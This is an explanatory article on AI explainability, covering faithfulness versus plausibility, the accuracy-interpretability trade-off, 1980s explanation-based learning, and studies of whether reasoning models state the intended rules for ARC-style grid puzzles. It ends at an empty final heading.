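# Explainability of AI systems: how it relates to generalisation, task complexity and capability

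## What it means to explain an AI system, and three expectations about capable ones

The explainability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people can get an understandable account of what it does and why, whether the account comes from outsiders or from the system itself. Interpretability is narrower, covering only the degree to which people can understand the system's internal workings. An explanation is an account, shorter than the full computation, that lets someone understand or predict what the system does. Usage varies, and the textbook chapter *Interpretability* treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. It offers two definitions, one about understanding the cause of a decision and the other about consistently predicting the model's result. The same system can be interpretable under one definition but not the other.

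Early AI programs drew logical inferences from symbols and could print a trace of their steps. Even so, Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a program's inner workings often failed to satisfy its users. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's numbers until its outputs fit the data, and nobody chooses what the individual numbers mean. These models perform far better than the early programs but are much harder to understand.

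How explanation relates to capability depends partly on generalisation and task complexity. Generalisation is correct performance on cases that were not among the training examples. Researchers usually check it by holding back part of the data as a test set and measuring accuracy on it, as *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes. Task complexity is how much one must specify or compute to do a task correctly. In the toy example below, it is the length of the shortest correct statement of the task.

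### Four things called explanation

Räz proposes sorting explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. This distinguishes four quite different practices that are all called explanation.

A model simple enough to read is its own explanation. In a generalised additive model, the prediction is a sum, y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), and a person can plot the curve for each input. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a model of this family, with extra terms for pairs of inputs, that Caruana and colleagues trained to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. One of its 56 components showed that the predicted risk stayed low for patients under 20 and climbed steeply after 67. Another showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, the opposite of what doctors would expect.

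An outside approximation describes a model's behaviour without examining its internal workings. For example, to draw a partial dependence curve for age, an analyst sets every patient's age to 40, leaves all other values unchanged, runs the model on everyone and averages the predictions, then repeats this for 41, 42 and so on. Alternatively, the analyst trains a small second model to copy the large one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that such an approximation has to be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original everywhere could replace it. She prefers to call these approximations summaries of predictions.

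A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts of a network compute what, and researchers check it by intervening on those parts. If a group of units detects wheels, switching it off should impair the network's recognition of cars but not of cats.

A self-explanation is a model's account, in words, of its own answer or behaviour. Language models write one whenever a user asks. It is by far the easiest kind of explanation to obtain, but readers cannot tell from the text alone whether it is correct.

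### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how right the explanation sounds to the person who hears it. Simulatability is how much the explanation helps an observer predict the system's outputs on new inputs.

Suppose a network with 10,000 weights has learned to refuse a loan exactly when the applicant earns less than 20,000 a year. Out of 100 applicants, 30 earn less than that, and 28 of those 30 rent their homes. Only 2 of the other 70 rent.

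| Account of the network | Faithful | Plausible | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses people who earn under 20,000 | Yes | Yes | 100 of 100 |
| It refuses people who rent | No | Fairly | 96 of 100 |
| It weighs whether the applicant can afford the repayments | No | Very | Few, for want of a cut-off |
| A printout of every weight and multiplication | Yes | No | None that a person could make by hand |

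The printout is as long as the computation, so strictly it is not an explanation, but it marks one end of the scale. The account about renting predicts well but is false, and this shows only when something changes. If a poor tenant buys a house, the network should approve the loan according to that account, but it still rejects it. Weld and Bansal therefore prefer a criterion other than plain prediction: a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can tell how a change to one feature will change the output.

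Rudin gives a real example, the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, with race among the inputs, and claimed that the score depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate a score that doesn't. Rudin concludes that ProPublica's model did not show which features COMPAS uses.

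Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, automated the prediction test. They turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up its per-feature curves, fitting only an overall level, and measured how well the sum reproduced the model's outputs on held-back data. On their scale, 1 is perfect reproduction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Partial dependence curves scored 0.70 across 13 real datasets. Shuffling the values within each curve lowered the score to −0.65.

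They then tried five established quality measures on intact and damaged explanations. Two of the five, complexity and sparseness, give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on few features. These two ranked the intact version higher only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance. Noise tends to inflate some feature at random, so a damaged explanation can score well because it appears to rely on that one feature. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their own test also has a limitation, since an explanation scattered across forty features could score well and still be useless to a person.

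### A table and a rule

A simple example shows why explanation might be related to generalisation. Suppose a system must accept some whole numbers and reject others, and has been given the right answers for 0 to 99. A table of 100 entries (0 accept, 1 reject, 2 accept, and so on) gets all of them right, and so does the rule "even numbers are accepted", so no test on those numbers can distinguish the two. The table has no entry for 100, but the rule still gives the right answer. Extending the table to 999 takes 900 more entries, while the rule stays the same length. The rule is both short and able to handle new numbers because it uses a regularity in the answers.

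Anyone can look up any entry in the table, and a copy of it would be perfectly faithful, but the table does not use the regularity. Adding an instruction to copy the nearest entry does not help much, because the nearest entry for every number from 100 upwards is 99, so the system rejects them all and is right half the time.

The hundred examples also don't determine the rule, because "accept even numbers below 100 and odd numbers from 100 on" fits them equally well. Choosing the shorter rule means assuming that the pattern continues.

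Even if a system generalises well, it may use a method that can't be stated briefly. For example, telling chairs from stools in photographs may take thousands of small cues, none of them decisive. For some functions, it has been proved that any account below a certain length must be wrong for at least one input.

It can also fail because a system may state a rule it does not use. If the table is labelled "accepts even numbers", the label is accurate up to 99 and wrong for larger numbers. A harder case is a program that checks only whether the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, but prints "I divided by two and checked the remainder". Its answers match that message for every whole number, so showing that the message is false requires inspecting the program itself.

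### Accuracy at the price of explainability

People have three expectations about capable AI systems: that more accurate systems are less explainable, that systems which generalise better have clearer concepts, and that explaining is a separate skill. All three could be true, because they concern different things. The first is mostly about readable models, the second is about what researchers find inside networks, and the third is about the explanations systems give of themselves.

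The classic statement of the claim about accuracy is *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* by the statistician Leo Breiman (2001). Breiman contrasted statisticians who assume a simple model of how the data arose with a newer community that judges an algorithm by its predictions alone. His main example compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a sequence of questions about the input. In a random forest, perhaps 100 trees, built with some randomness, vote on the answer. Compared with single trees, forests cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. He gave forests A+ for prediction but F for interpretability, since nobody can follow how so many trees produce the answer. He called this conflict between accuracy and interpretability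 the Occam dilemma, and advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand afterwards.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built a programme on the same premise in 2017. Gunning and Aha describe an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and illustrate it with a graph that places deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the other. The programme aimed to find techniques that lose less of one to gain the other.

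Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She notes that the DARPA graph of this trade-off isn't based on data and has no units on its axes, and that comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with deep learning from 2018 would be an unfair test of interpretable models. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, where simple classifiers often match complex ones after proper preparation. For example, a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, accuracy differed by at most 1% between algorithms on a fixed dataset. Researchers found errors in the data because they could read the results, and correcting those errors improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm.

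*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the reply a theoretical basis. It starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. Noise in the outcomes makes complicated models generalise worse, which pushes the analyst towards a simpler class of models, and a larger share of the models in that class perform about equally well. When the set of good models is large, it probably contains a simple one. The argument requires noisy outcomes and simple functions that can approximate the complex ones. It does not apply where each input has one right label, as in most image recognition, and Rudin grants that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language.

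Breiman's figures fit this reading loosely, though ten datasets are too few to prove it. The forest removed almost three quarters of the error in recognising letters, where each example has one correct label. Diabetes is only partly predictable from the eight measurements used, and the error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

The latest measurements still show a small gap in accuracy between opaque and additive models. Selbæk and Hammer scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four opaque models averaged 0.917, and an additive model fitted to the same data reached 0.900. They read this as leaning against Rudin's position. Their comparison did not include a model with pairwise terms, such as the pneumonia model, which might have closed part of the gap. They also built a predictor from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction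 among the input features, and it reached 0.895. They attribute the difference between this predictor and the opaque models to interactions between features, which a sum of one-feature curves cannot express. So the explanation leaves out the interactions that make the opaque models more accurate, which weakens the case for keeping an opaque model and explaining it afterwards.

Other recent work finds different drawbacks to readable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones optimising for compactness take significantly longer to train. They tested no opaque models, so their results do not measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a large network for tabular data whose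 final step is a weighted average of training labels. It came within 0.2% of its opaque counterpart on 55 datasets. Users can inspect the weights, but these show only which training cases counted, not why the network treated them as similar.

Surveys still disagree about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) presents it as the general trend, while *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls it contentious. Specifying the task resolves much of the disagreement. An interpretable model seems to lose little or no accuracy on noisy tabular data, but the most accurate systems for images and text are opaque, and Rudin's theory gives no reason to expect a simple model to match them.

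### Generalisation and clearer concepts

The even-number example suggests a more hopeful view. A system that does well on new cases must have learned regularities that hold beyond its training data. People have words for many such regularities, so a system that generalises better should contain more parts that people can name. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, has sketched a curve in which interpretability falls and then recovers for a while as models get stronger.

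This hope is about networks of one kind that differ in how well they generalise. A fair test would hold the architecture fixed, vary how well the network generalises, and see whether its features (the internal patterns that respond to one recognisable property of the input) become easier to identify as generalisation improves. Breiman's forests seem to count against the hope, since they generalise better than trees and are harder to read, but he compared two different methods rather than networks of one kind.

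The reverse inference does not hold, because a clear concept can be the wrong one. The asthma component of the pneumonia model was very clear. Weld and Bansal report that it probably arose because patients with asthma typically received prompt and aggressive treatment, so fewer of them died. The model would have dangerously underestimated the risk to an asthmatic patient who had not had that care. It was highly accurate on its test set, but a test set from the same source will not reveal this kind of error. Because the component was clear, doctors had the chance to notice the problem and either set the asthma term to zero or add a feature recording whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient.

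### Explaining as a separate skill

Producing an answer and explaining it are different tasks, and a system may be good at one and bad at the other. In one design that Gunning and Aha describe, developers train a second deep network to generate explanations, much as networks generate captions for images, without identifying what the features of the original network mean. This design does not guarantee that the explanations match what the first network computed. A language model uses a single network for both tasks, but the explanation is still separate output, and learning to explain well may take training beyond what is needed to learn to answer.

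Weld and Bansal cite psychological experiments in which people preferred an explanation with one clause to a conjunction, even when the conjunction was more probable. In other experiments they cite, merely presenting an explanation for a claim made people think the claim more likely. Training on human approval would therefore favour plausible explanations, whether or not they were faithful.

If explaining a task is a separate skill from performing it, testing both should reveal some models that solve problems but misstate the rule behind them, and others that state a rule correctly and then break it on the next example.

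## Programs that learned from one example by explaining it

Explanation-based generalisation, a method from the 1980s, made explaining part of learning. A program received one example of a concept, used rules its programmers had written to prove that the example fitted the concept, and derived a general rule from the proof.

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) set out a common form for several programs of this kind. Most other learning programs of the time looked for features shared by many examples. Those programs had to favour some rules over others in advance, as one does in choosing the shorter rule for the even numbers, and they could not justify the rule they chose. *Explanation-Based Learning* (DeJong and Mooney, 1986), in the journal's next issue, made six criticisms of the first paper and presented a modified method.

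### Four inputs and two steps

Mitchell and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a proof that the example satisfies the definition of the concept. Their method needs four inputs, which the table illustrates with one of their examples, deciding when it is safe to stack one object on another.

| Input | What it is | In the stacking example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal concept | A definition of the concept to learn | x is safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or x is lighter than y |
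| Training example | One case that fits the concept | A particular box on a particular end table |
| Domain theory | Rules and facts for explaining why the example fits | How to work out weights and compare them |
| Operationality criterion | The terms in which the program must state the learned rule | Features that describe the examples, such as volume, and easy tests such as "less than" |

The program needs the fourth input, the criterion, because it already has a correct definition of the concept and could otherwise return that definition unchanged, without learning anything. The definition depends on whether one object is lighter than another, but the descriptions of objects give volumes and densities, so the program needs a rule based on volume and density.

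The program first builds the proof, stopping when every branch ends in terms the criterion allows. It then works back through the proof from the goal concept to find conditions under which the same steps would hold for other objects. These conditions become the rule, and the program discards everything else about the example.

### A box on an end table

In the training example, Object 1, a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, is on Object 2, a blue end table. The two objects have owners of different sexes.

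The domain theory has four entries:

- If an object has volume v and density d, its weight is v × d.
- If p weighs less than q, then p is lighter than q.
- An end table weighs 5, by default.
- 0.1 is less than 5.

From these the program builds a proof tree, in which each line rests on the lines indented beneath it:

- Object 1 is safe to stack on Object 2.
  - Object 1 is lighter than Object 2.
    - Object 1 weighs 0.1.
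      - Its volume is 1 and its density is 0.1.
    - Object 2 weighs 5.
      - It is an end table.
    - 0.1 is less than 5.

The tree does not include the colours, the owners or the fact that Object 1 is a box, because no rule connects them with weight. It also does not include the fact that Object 1 is standing on the table, because the proof does not need it.

To generalise, the program starts again from "x is safe to stack on y", without naming any objects. The definition turns this into "x is lighter than y", and the comparison rule turns that into "x weighs less than y". The program then replaces the weight of x with v × d, and the weight of y with 5 on condition that y is an end table. The resulting rule is:

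*If x has volume v and density d, y is an end table, and v × d is less than 5, then x is safe to stack on y.*

The box's own measurements have become variables, but the 5 stays because the theory gives that figure for every end table. Mitchell and colleagues use this case to show why it is not enough to replace each constant in the explanation with a variable, as some earlier programs had done. A program that searched for shared features would have struggled to find the condition on v × d, because it would first have had to consider a vast number of simpler, irrelevant features.

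If the theory is correct, the rule also works for new cases. An object with volume 20 and density 0.2 weighs 4, so it satisfies the rule, although both numbers differ from those in the example. At the same density, an object with volume 30 weighs 6, and the rule doesn't settle the case because it states only a sufficient condition.

The learned rule is also narrower than the goal concept. The proof relied on weight, so the rule ignores cases where stacking is safe because the lower object is not fragile. DeJong and Mooney add the case of an ashtray of unknown density with a default weight of 1. The theory implies that the ashtray is lighter than the end table, but the learned rule doesn't apply because it requires a volume and a density.

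### Why one example is enough

The hundred examples in the even-number case did not determine the rule. In explanation-based generalisation, the rule follows logically from the definition and the domain theory, and the example adds no evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that examples are in principle unnecessary. They mention a program that turned general advice about the card game Hearts into usable procedures without using examples.

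An example still helps direct the program's work. In another case, the program starts from a functional definition of a cup (a stable, liftable, open vessel) and derives a description based on visible parts, such as a handle and a flat bottom. Without an example, it would have to derive every possible design for a cup, including many that nobody has made.

A program called LEX2 learned when it is useful to move a constant outside an integral. Its example was the integral of 7x², which is solved by moving the 7 outside and then applying the power rule. LEX2 generalised this to any constant times any power of x except −1. The example did not involve a power of −1, so the exception came from the program's theory, in which the power rule does not cover that case.

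The explanation in these programs is faithful by construction, since the program computes the new rule from the proof. If the proof had relied on fragility, the rule would have been about fragility. But the rule is guaranteed only to follow from the theory. If a particular end table weighed 2, the rule would still classify a box that weighs 4 as safe to stack on it, because the theory assigns every end table a weight of 5.

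### Whether the program learns anything new

One objection is that such a program only works out what it already knew implicitly. Mitchell and colleagues agree that this is true but call it somewhat misleading. Someone who knows the rules of chess in principle knows everything about the game, including the best strategy, because it all follows from the rules, but that person still has more to learn.

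The reply works if learning includes making knowledge usable, but anyone who makes it also concedes that these programs got their ability to handle new cases from the people who wrote the theory. Mitchell and colleagues call this dependence on the theory a significant limitation. They write that for most real tasks it is unrealistic to assume that a learner starts with a theory strong enough to prove its conclusions, and they describe three ways a theory can fall short.

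An incomplete theory does not allow a proof, but it can suggest what is relevant. Economic theory is not enough to prove why a particular stock doubled in a year, but it suggests that the company's cash is relevant and the president's middle initial is not. Patrick Winston's ANALOGY program relied on suggestions of this kind. It had no general rules about cups, so it explained why a cup is stable by comparing its flat bottom with a brick's, and why it is liftable by comparing its handle with a suitcase's. It then generalised as though each comparison were a universal law. DeJong and Mooney show how this can fail with a cup that has a suitcase handle over the top, like a small pail. The cup is liftable, but the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. They suggest that after such a failure a program could use its explanation to find the faulty step, which would help it repair the error.

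An intractable theory contains the answer, but the proof is too long to find. The rules of chess determine whether a given opening move is good, but nobody could work through the proof. Mitchell and colleagues note that people use approximations instead, such as the idea that a king is safe when many friendly pieces surround it. A rule based on an approximation lacks the guarantee of a rule derived from the full theory.

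An inconsistent theory supports contradictory proofs. For example, the stacking theory gives an end table a weight of 5, but if the program has the table's volume and density, it can also calculate a different weight.

Even a good theory does not determine how general the rule should be. DeJong and Mooney's program learned from a story in which John kidnaps Mary, telephones her father Fred, and releases her for $250,000. Both their method and that of Mitchell and colleagues ignore Mary's blue jeans, which are not part of the proof. The telephone call is part of the proof because it explains how Fred learned the terms, so DeJong and Mooney argue that the method of Mitchell and colleagues would produce a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone. Their modified method replaces details with the most general action or state that still supports the goal, so the call becomes any kind of communication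 and the father becomes anyone close to the victim. This works only if the program already has a general concept of communication. Mitchell and colleagues point out that kidnapping, bargaining for money and bargaining for wealth would all explain the story, and that choosing between them depends on which concept will be useful later.

### Correct rules that slow a program down

Many explanation-based programs learned rules to solve problems faster. PRODIGY, a general problem solver, learned control rules about which step to try next, but testing whether a stored rule applied at each decision took time. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Explanation Based Learning*, warned that the method can produce complex expressions that are slow to use, and had PRODIGY compress what it learned. *Explanation-Based Generalization* had already noted that a rule for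 integrals would be worse than useless if testing it required finding out whether the integral was solvable.

*Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) defines a useful rule as one that saves more time in total than it takes to test. If a rule applies in a fraction f of decisions, saves time s when it applies and takes time c to test, it is worth keeping only if f × s is greater than c. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, but applies in only one decision out of 100 and takes 5 milliseconds to test. It saves an average of 2 milliseconds per decision, less than the time spent testing it, so the program would be faster without it even though the rule is correct. A program that keeps storing such rules becomes slower as it learns.

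Researchers named this the utility problem. *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) describes a version of PRODIGY that estimates the benefits and drawbacks of the rules it learns. The problem also arose outside PRODIGY. *COMPOSER*, a later paper on a probabilistic remedy, cites four earlier works in which learning made planning worse.

The method suits some problems better than others. According to *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, PRODIGY's success depends on finding explanations that are not recursive, meaning that they do not repeatedly apply the same reasoning to its own result. Clearing the bottom block of a tower is a recursive problem, because it requires first clearing the block above it, and so on upwards. Proofs for towers of different heights therefore differ in length, and a program that generalises each proof separately may end up with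 a rule for every height. The paper also predicts that a program that transforms the problem description in advance can match PRODIGY's performance in some cases, which fits the admission that examples are not strictly necessary.

### Testing whether people understand learned programs

A person may not be able to follow a rule derived from a proof. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) turned them into an experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express in symbols what it has learned. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach the result to a person, who must then do better than someone who studied only the training data.

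Muggleton and colleagues argue that explanation-based systems do not meet the ultra-strong criterion, because nothing guarantees that a person will understand a formal proof. They worked with inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. Some more recent program-learning systems keep part of the 1980s idea. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learns by completing a proof, much as explanation-based programs did, but it can invent missing rules and so does not need a complete theory. Igor, which learns functional programs instead of logical rules, takes a record of a program's steps and explains it as the unfolding of an unknown recursive function. (Researchers have also applied program search to puzzles on coloured grids, where a solver has to find the rule from a few examples.)

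They defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. This is close to simulatability, except that people predict what follows from a set of rules rather than what a whole system will do.

Their first experiment tested 87 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. The researchers analysed results from 78 of them, because three did not finish and six answered "don't know" to more than half the questions. Each student saw four short programs that defined family relations under the uninformative name "p", answered seven questions about each program, and tried to give it a meaningful name. The programs used the words "father" and "mother" for some students and meaningless labels for others. Each student saw two of the programs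 with an extra helper term, equivalent to "parent", and two without it.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Students who named it wrongly | Their mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The remaining students gave no name. Those who recognised a relation answered more questions correctly, but this doesn't show that finding a name causes understanding, since students who understood a program would find it easier both to name the relation and to answer the questions. Students who took longer tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.38.

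Shortening a program had little effect. The helper term cuts the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but it raised scores in only one combination of conditions, and that result was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09). Without the helper, ancestor and grandparent both take four rules, but students did worse on ancestor, which is recursive. Fatigue may explain some of that difference, because ancestor always came last. The procedure was also easier than the definition of comprehensibility implies, because students saw the program again with the first question, while the definition has people work without looking at it again.

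The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a relation between substances in a fictitious chemistry, and gave people either examples or the definition that Metagol had learned. People could not work out the relation from the examples, but they could apply Metagol's definition correctly. For this concept, people learned something from the program that they had failed to learn from the data. However, the difficulty came from the disguise, since everyone knows what a grandparent is. The relation takes only three or four rules to define, so the experiment does not show whether people could use a learned program of several hundred rules.

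## Grid puzzles: do models state the rule they were meant to find?

The programs of the 1980s relied on a theory that their programmers supplied. Without one, a learner has to choose among the many rules that fit its examples. Finding a rule or skill from a handful of examples is called few-shot learning. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a prominent test of it.

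Each ARC puzzle has a few demonstrations, usually two to five. Each is a pair of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver then receives a new grid and must produce the matching output with every cell correct. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as what counts as an object, how to compare small quantities, and simple geometry.

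ARC scores count correct grids, so they don't show how a solver found them. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) points out that a system might solve a puzzle about counting without using any general idea of counting. The benchmark has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and three test grids for each puzzle, 480 in all. A system that has a concept should solve most of the puzzles based on it, however different they look. People who had three attempts solved 83% to 97% of the test grids, depending on the concept. The language model GPT-4 solved 3% to 33%.

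### Solving a puzzle from another person's instructions

People have shown that words are enough to convey the rules of most ARC puzzles, so when a model fails to state one, the reason is probably not just that the rule is hard to put into words. *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) presents LARC, a dataset collected through a two-player game. A describer looked at the demonstrations and wrote down what to expect in the input, how large the output should be, and how to make it. A builder, who never saw the demonstrations, tried to draw the output using only these instructions and a new input grid.

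For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one of several descriptions led a builder to the correct grid. Describers could read earlier descriptions that had passed a check. Individual attempts succeeded less often, about 75% of the time for describers who tried to solve the puzzle after writing their instructions and about 50% for builders.

The successful descriptions differ from computer programs. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled a sample of phrases and found that steps to carry out were about as common as remarks on which ideas matter and checks to help the builder catch a misreading. Describers seem to have expected that the steps alone would be ambiguous. *ARCANA* (2026), a newer benchmark of this kind, comes with a solver that writes its rules as code because rules in words are often ambiguous or inconsistent, but some of the benchmark's own rules are hard to express in code.

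### Writing a program or predicting the grid

A solver can also skip the rule and predict the output grid directly. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches by training two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on the same artificial puzzles. One version wrote many Python programs for each puzzle, kept those that reproduced every demonstration, and ran one of them on the test input. The other predicted the test output without writing a program.

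On 400 ARC puzzles, the best version that wrote programs solved 38%, and the best version that predicted the answer directly solved 43%. A combination that tried programs first and fell back on direct prediction solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. In a controlled comparison, the two approaches mostly solved different puzzles. Li and colleagues retrained both versions from different random starting points and found that each kept solving much the same puzzles, so the difference was not due to chance. On ConceptARC, programs did better at counting, while direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

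When the solver runs a program to get its answer, the program is a faithful explanation by construction, like the proofs of the 1980s. Direct prediction supplies no explanation, but it solved some puzzles for which the same model, with the same training puzzles, could not write a working program. These systems could therefore generalise from a few examples without being able to state a rule. About 9% of the programs that fitted every demonstration still gave the wrong test grid, so an explicit rule did not guarantee a correct answer.

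*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports similar results from a competition the same year. The best entries that used only one approach scored around 40%, and all the top scores came from entries that combined approaches.

An earlier solver, described in Ferré's *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023), was designed to produce readable rules. It applied the preference for shorter rules by searching for the description of objects that compressed the demonstrations most. With a minute per puzzle, it found correct descriptions for 96 of 400 training puzzles, and many of these descriptions resembled the instructions that people had written for LARC. It was limited to the shapes and operations that Ferré had given it.

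### Removing the top and bottom objects

Later language models can give both a grid and a rule in words. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for both on all 480 ConceptARC tasks. All three are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) before they answer. The tasks had a text version, which showed each grid as rows of digits with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and an image version.

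The Santa Fe Institute team graded each rule by hand. A "correct-intended" rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. A "correct-unintended" rule also fits the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern. An "incorrect" rule does not fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, several shapes lie at different heights, and the output omits the highest and the lowest. A human participant wrote: "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave essentially the same rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by number of cells, smallest first, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two shapes on the list. Gemini's rule fitted the demonstrations, so the team graded it "correct-unintended", but it gave the wrong test grid.

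The two rules can give the same answer on some grids and different answers on others. Suppose, as an invented example, that every shape has four cells, so only the colour numbers affect Gemini's order.

| Colour numbers from top to bottom | The human rule removes | Gemini's rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 3 | Top and bottom | Top and bottom |
| 8, 1, 3 | Top and bottom | Middle and bottom |

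The rules give the same result on the first grid. In the second, the shapes are in the same places and only the colours differ, but Gemini's rule removes the wrong shape. The numbers are arbitrary labels for colours, and a person looking at the picture would not see them. On the same puzzle, o3 proposed removing every shape of the smallest size. The team graded this rule incorrect because it did not account for all the demonstrations.

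An unintended rule can also lead to the right answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, put them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This gives 5 for a row reading 2, 5, 8, where 5 is in the middle, but also for 5, 2, 8, where the middle value is 2. Claude's test grid happened to be correct, so a benchmark that scores only grids would have counted this as a success.

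Gemini's and Claude's rules both describe real patterns in the demonstrations, and Beger and colleagues do not call them mistakes. They grade whether the model found the concept a person would be expected to use.

### How often correct grids came with the intended rule

With text input, medium reasoning effort and no programming tools, o3 produced the correct grid for 77.1% of tasks, Gemini for 66.0% and Claude for 60.2%. People got 73% right on their first attempt. Claude's score was lower partly because of formatting, and it rose to 72.5% when the team also accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

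The team graded all three models' rules from runs in which the models could also write and execute Python. In those runs o3's accuracy was 75.6%. About 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or incorrect. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. (A rule that fails on one demonstration can still happen to give the right answer for the test grid.)

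The published percentages also allow a count in the other direction, of how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid.

| Model, with text input and Python | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 grids correct (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) | 23 of 65 (35%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) | 23 of 147 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) | 24 of 102 (24%) |

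The first column is high almost by definition, because the intended rule determines the correct grid and the model only has to apply it properly. The second column is more informative about generalisation. When their rule fitted every demonstration but missed the concept, o3 and Gemini produced the right grid only about half the time, and Claude did so less often. Puzzle difficulty may explain some of this, since a hard puzzle could lead to both more unintended rules and more mistakes in drawing the grid.

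Unintended rules were concentrated in certain concepts. Among the models' text-based rules that fitted the demonstrations, about 30% were unintended on average, but the figure was 71% for puzzles about which shape is at the top or bottom of an overlapping stack. In one of these, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour with the lowest density, defined as its number of cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. The shapes on top hide some of the bottom shape's cells, which lowers its density, so the rule works on the demonstrations. Beger and colleagues note that it would also work on the puzzle's other test grids, so even three tests per puzzle would not have exposed it. It would fail on a stack whose top shape was sparser than the bottom one.

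People's rules also mentioned objects, shapes and lines more often, while the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often. The team chose the word lists by inspection and regards this comparison as preliminary.

### Intended rules and wrong grids with images

When given the puzzles as images, the models often stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid. With Python available, 40.0% of o3's rules were correct-intended, but only 29.2% of its grids were correct. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. Grid accuracy therefore overstated how well the models found the intended concepts from text, and understated how well they found them from images.

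The team found errors that seemed at least partly visual in 49% of o3's image solutions and 77% of Gemini's, including wrong grid dimensions and objects placed slightly out of position. o3's accuracy on images was only 5.6% when it couldn't use Python, which gave it access to image-processing software for recovering the grid. Misreading images can't explain every failure, because models can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it when no image is involved.

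### Whether the stated rule produced the grid

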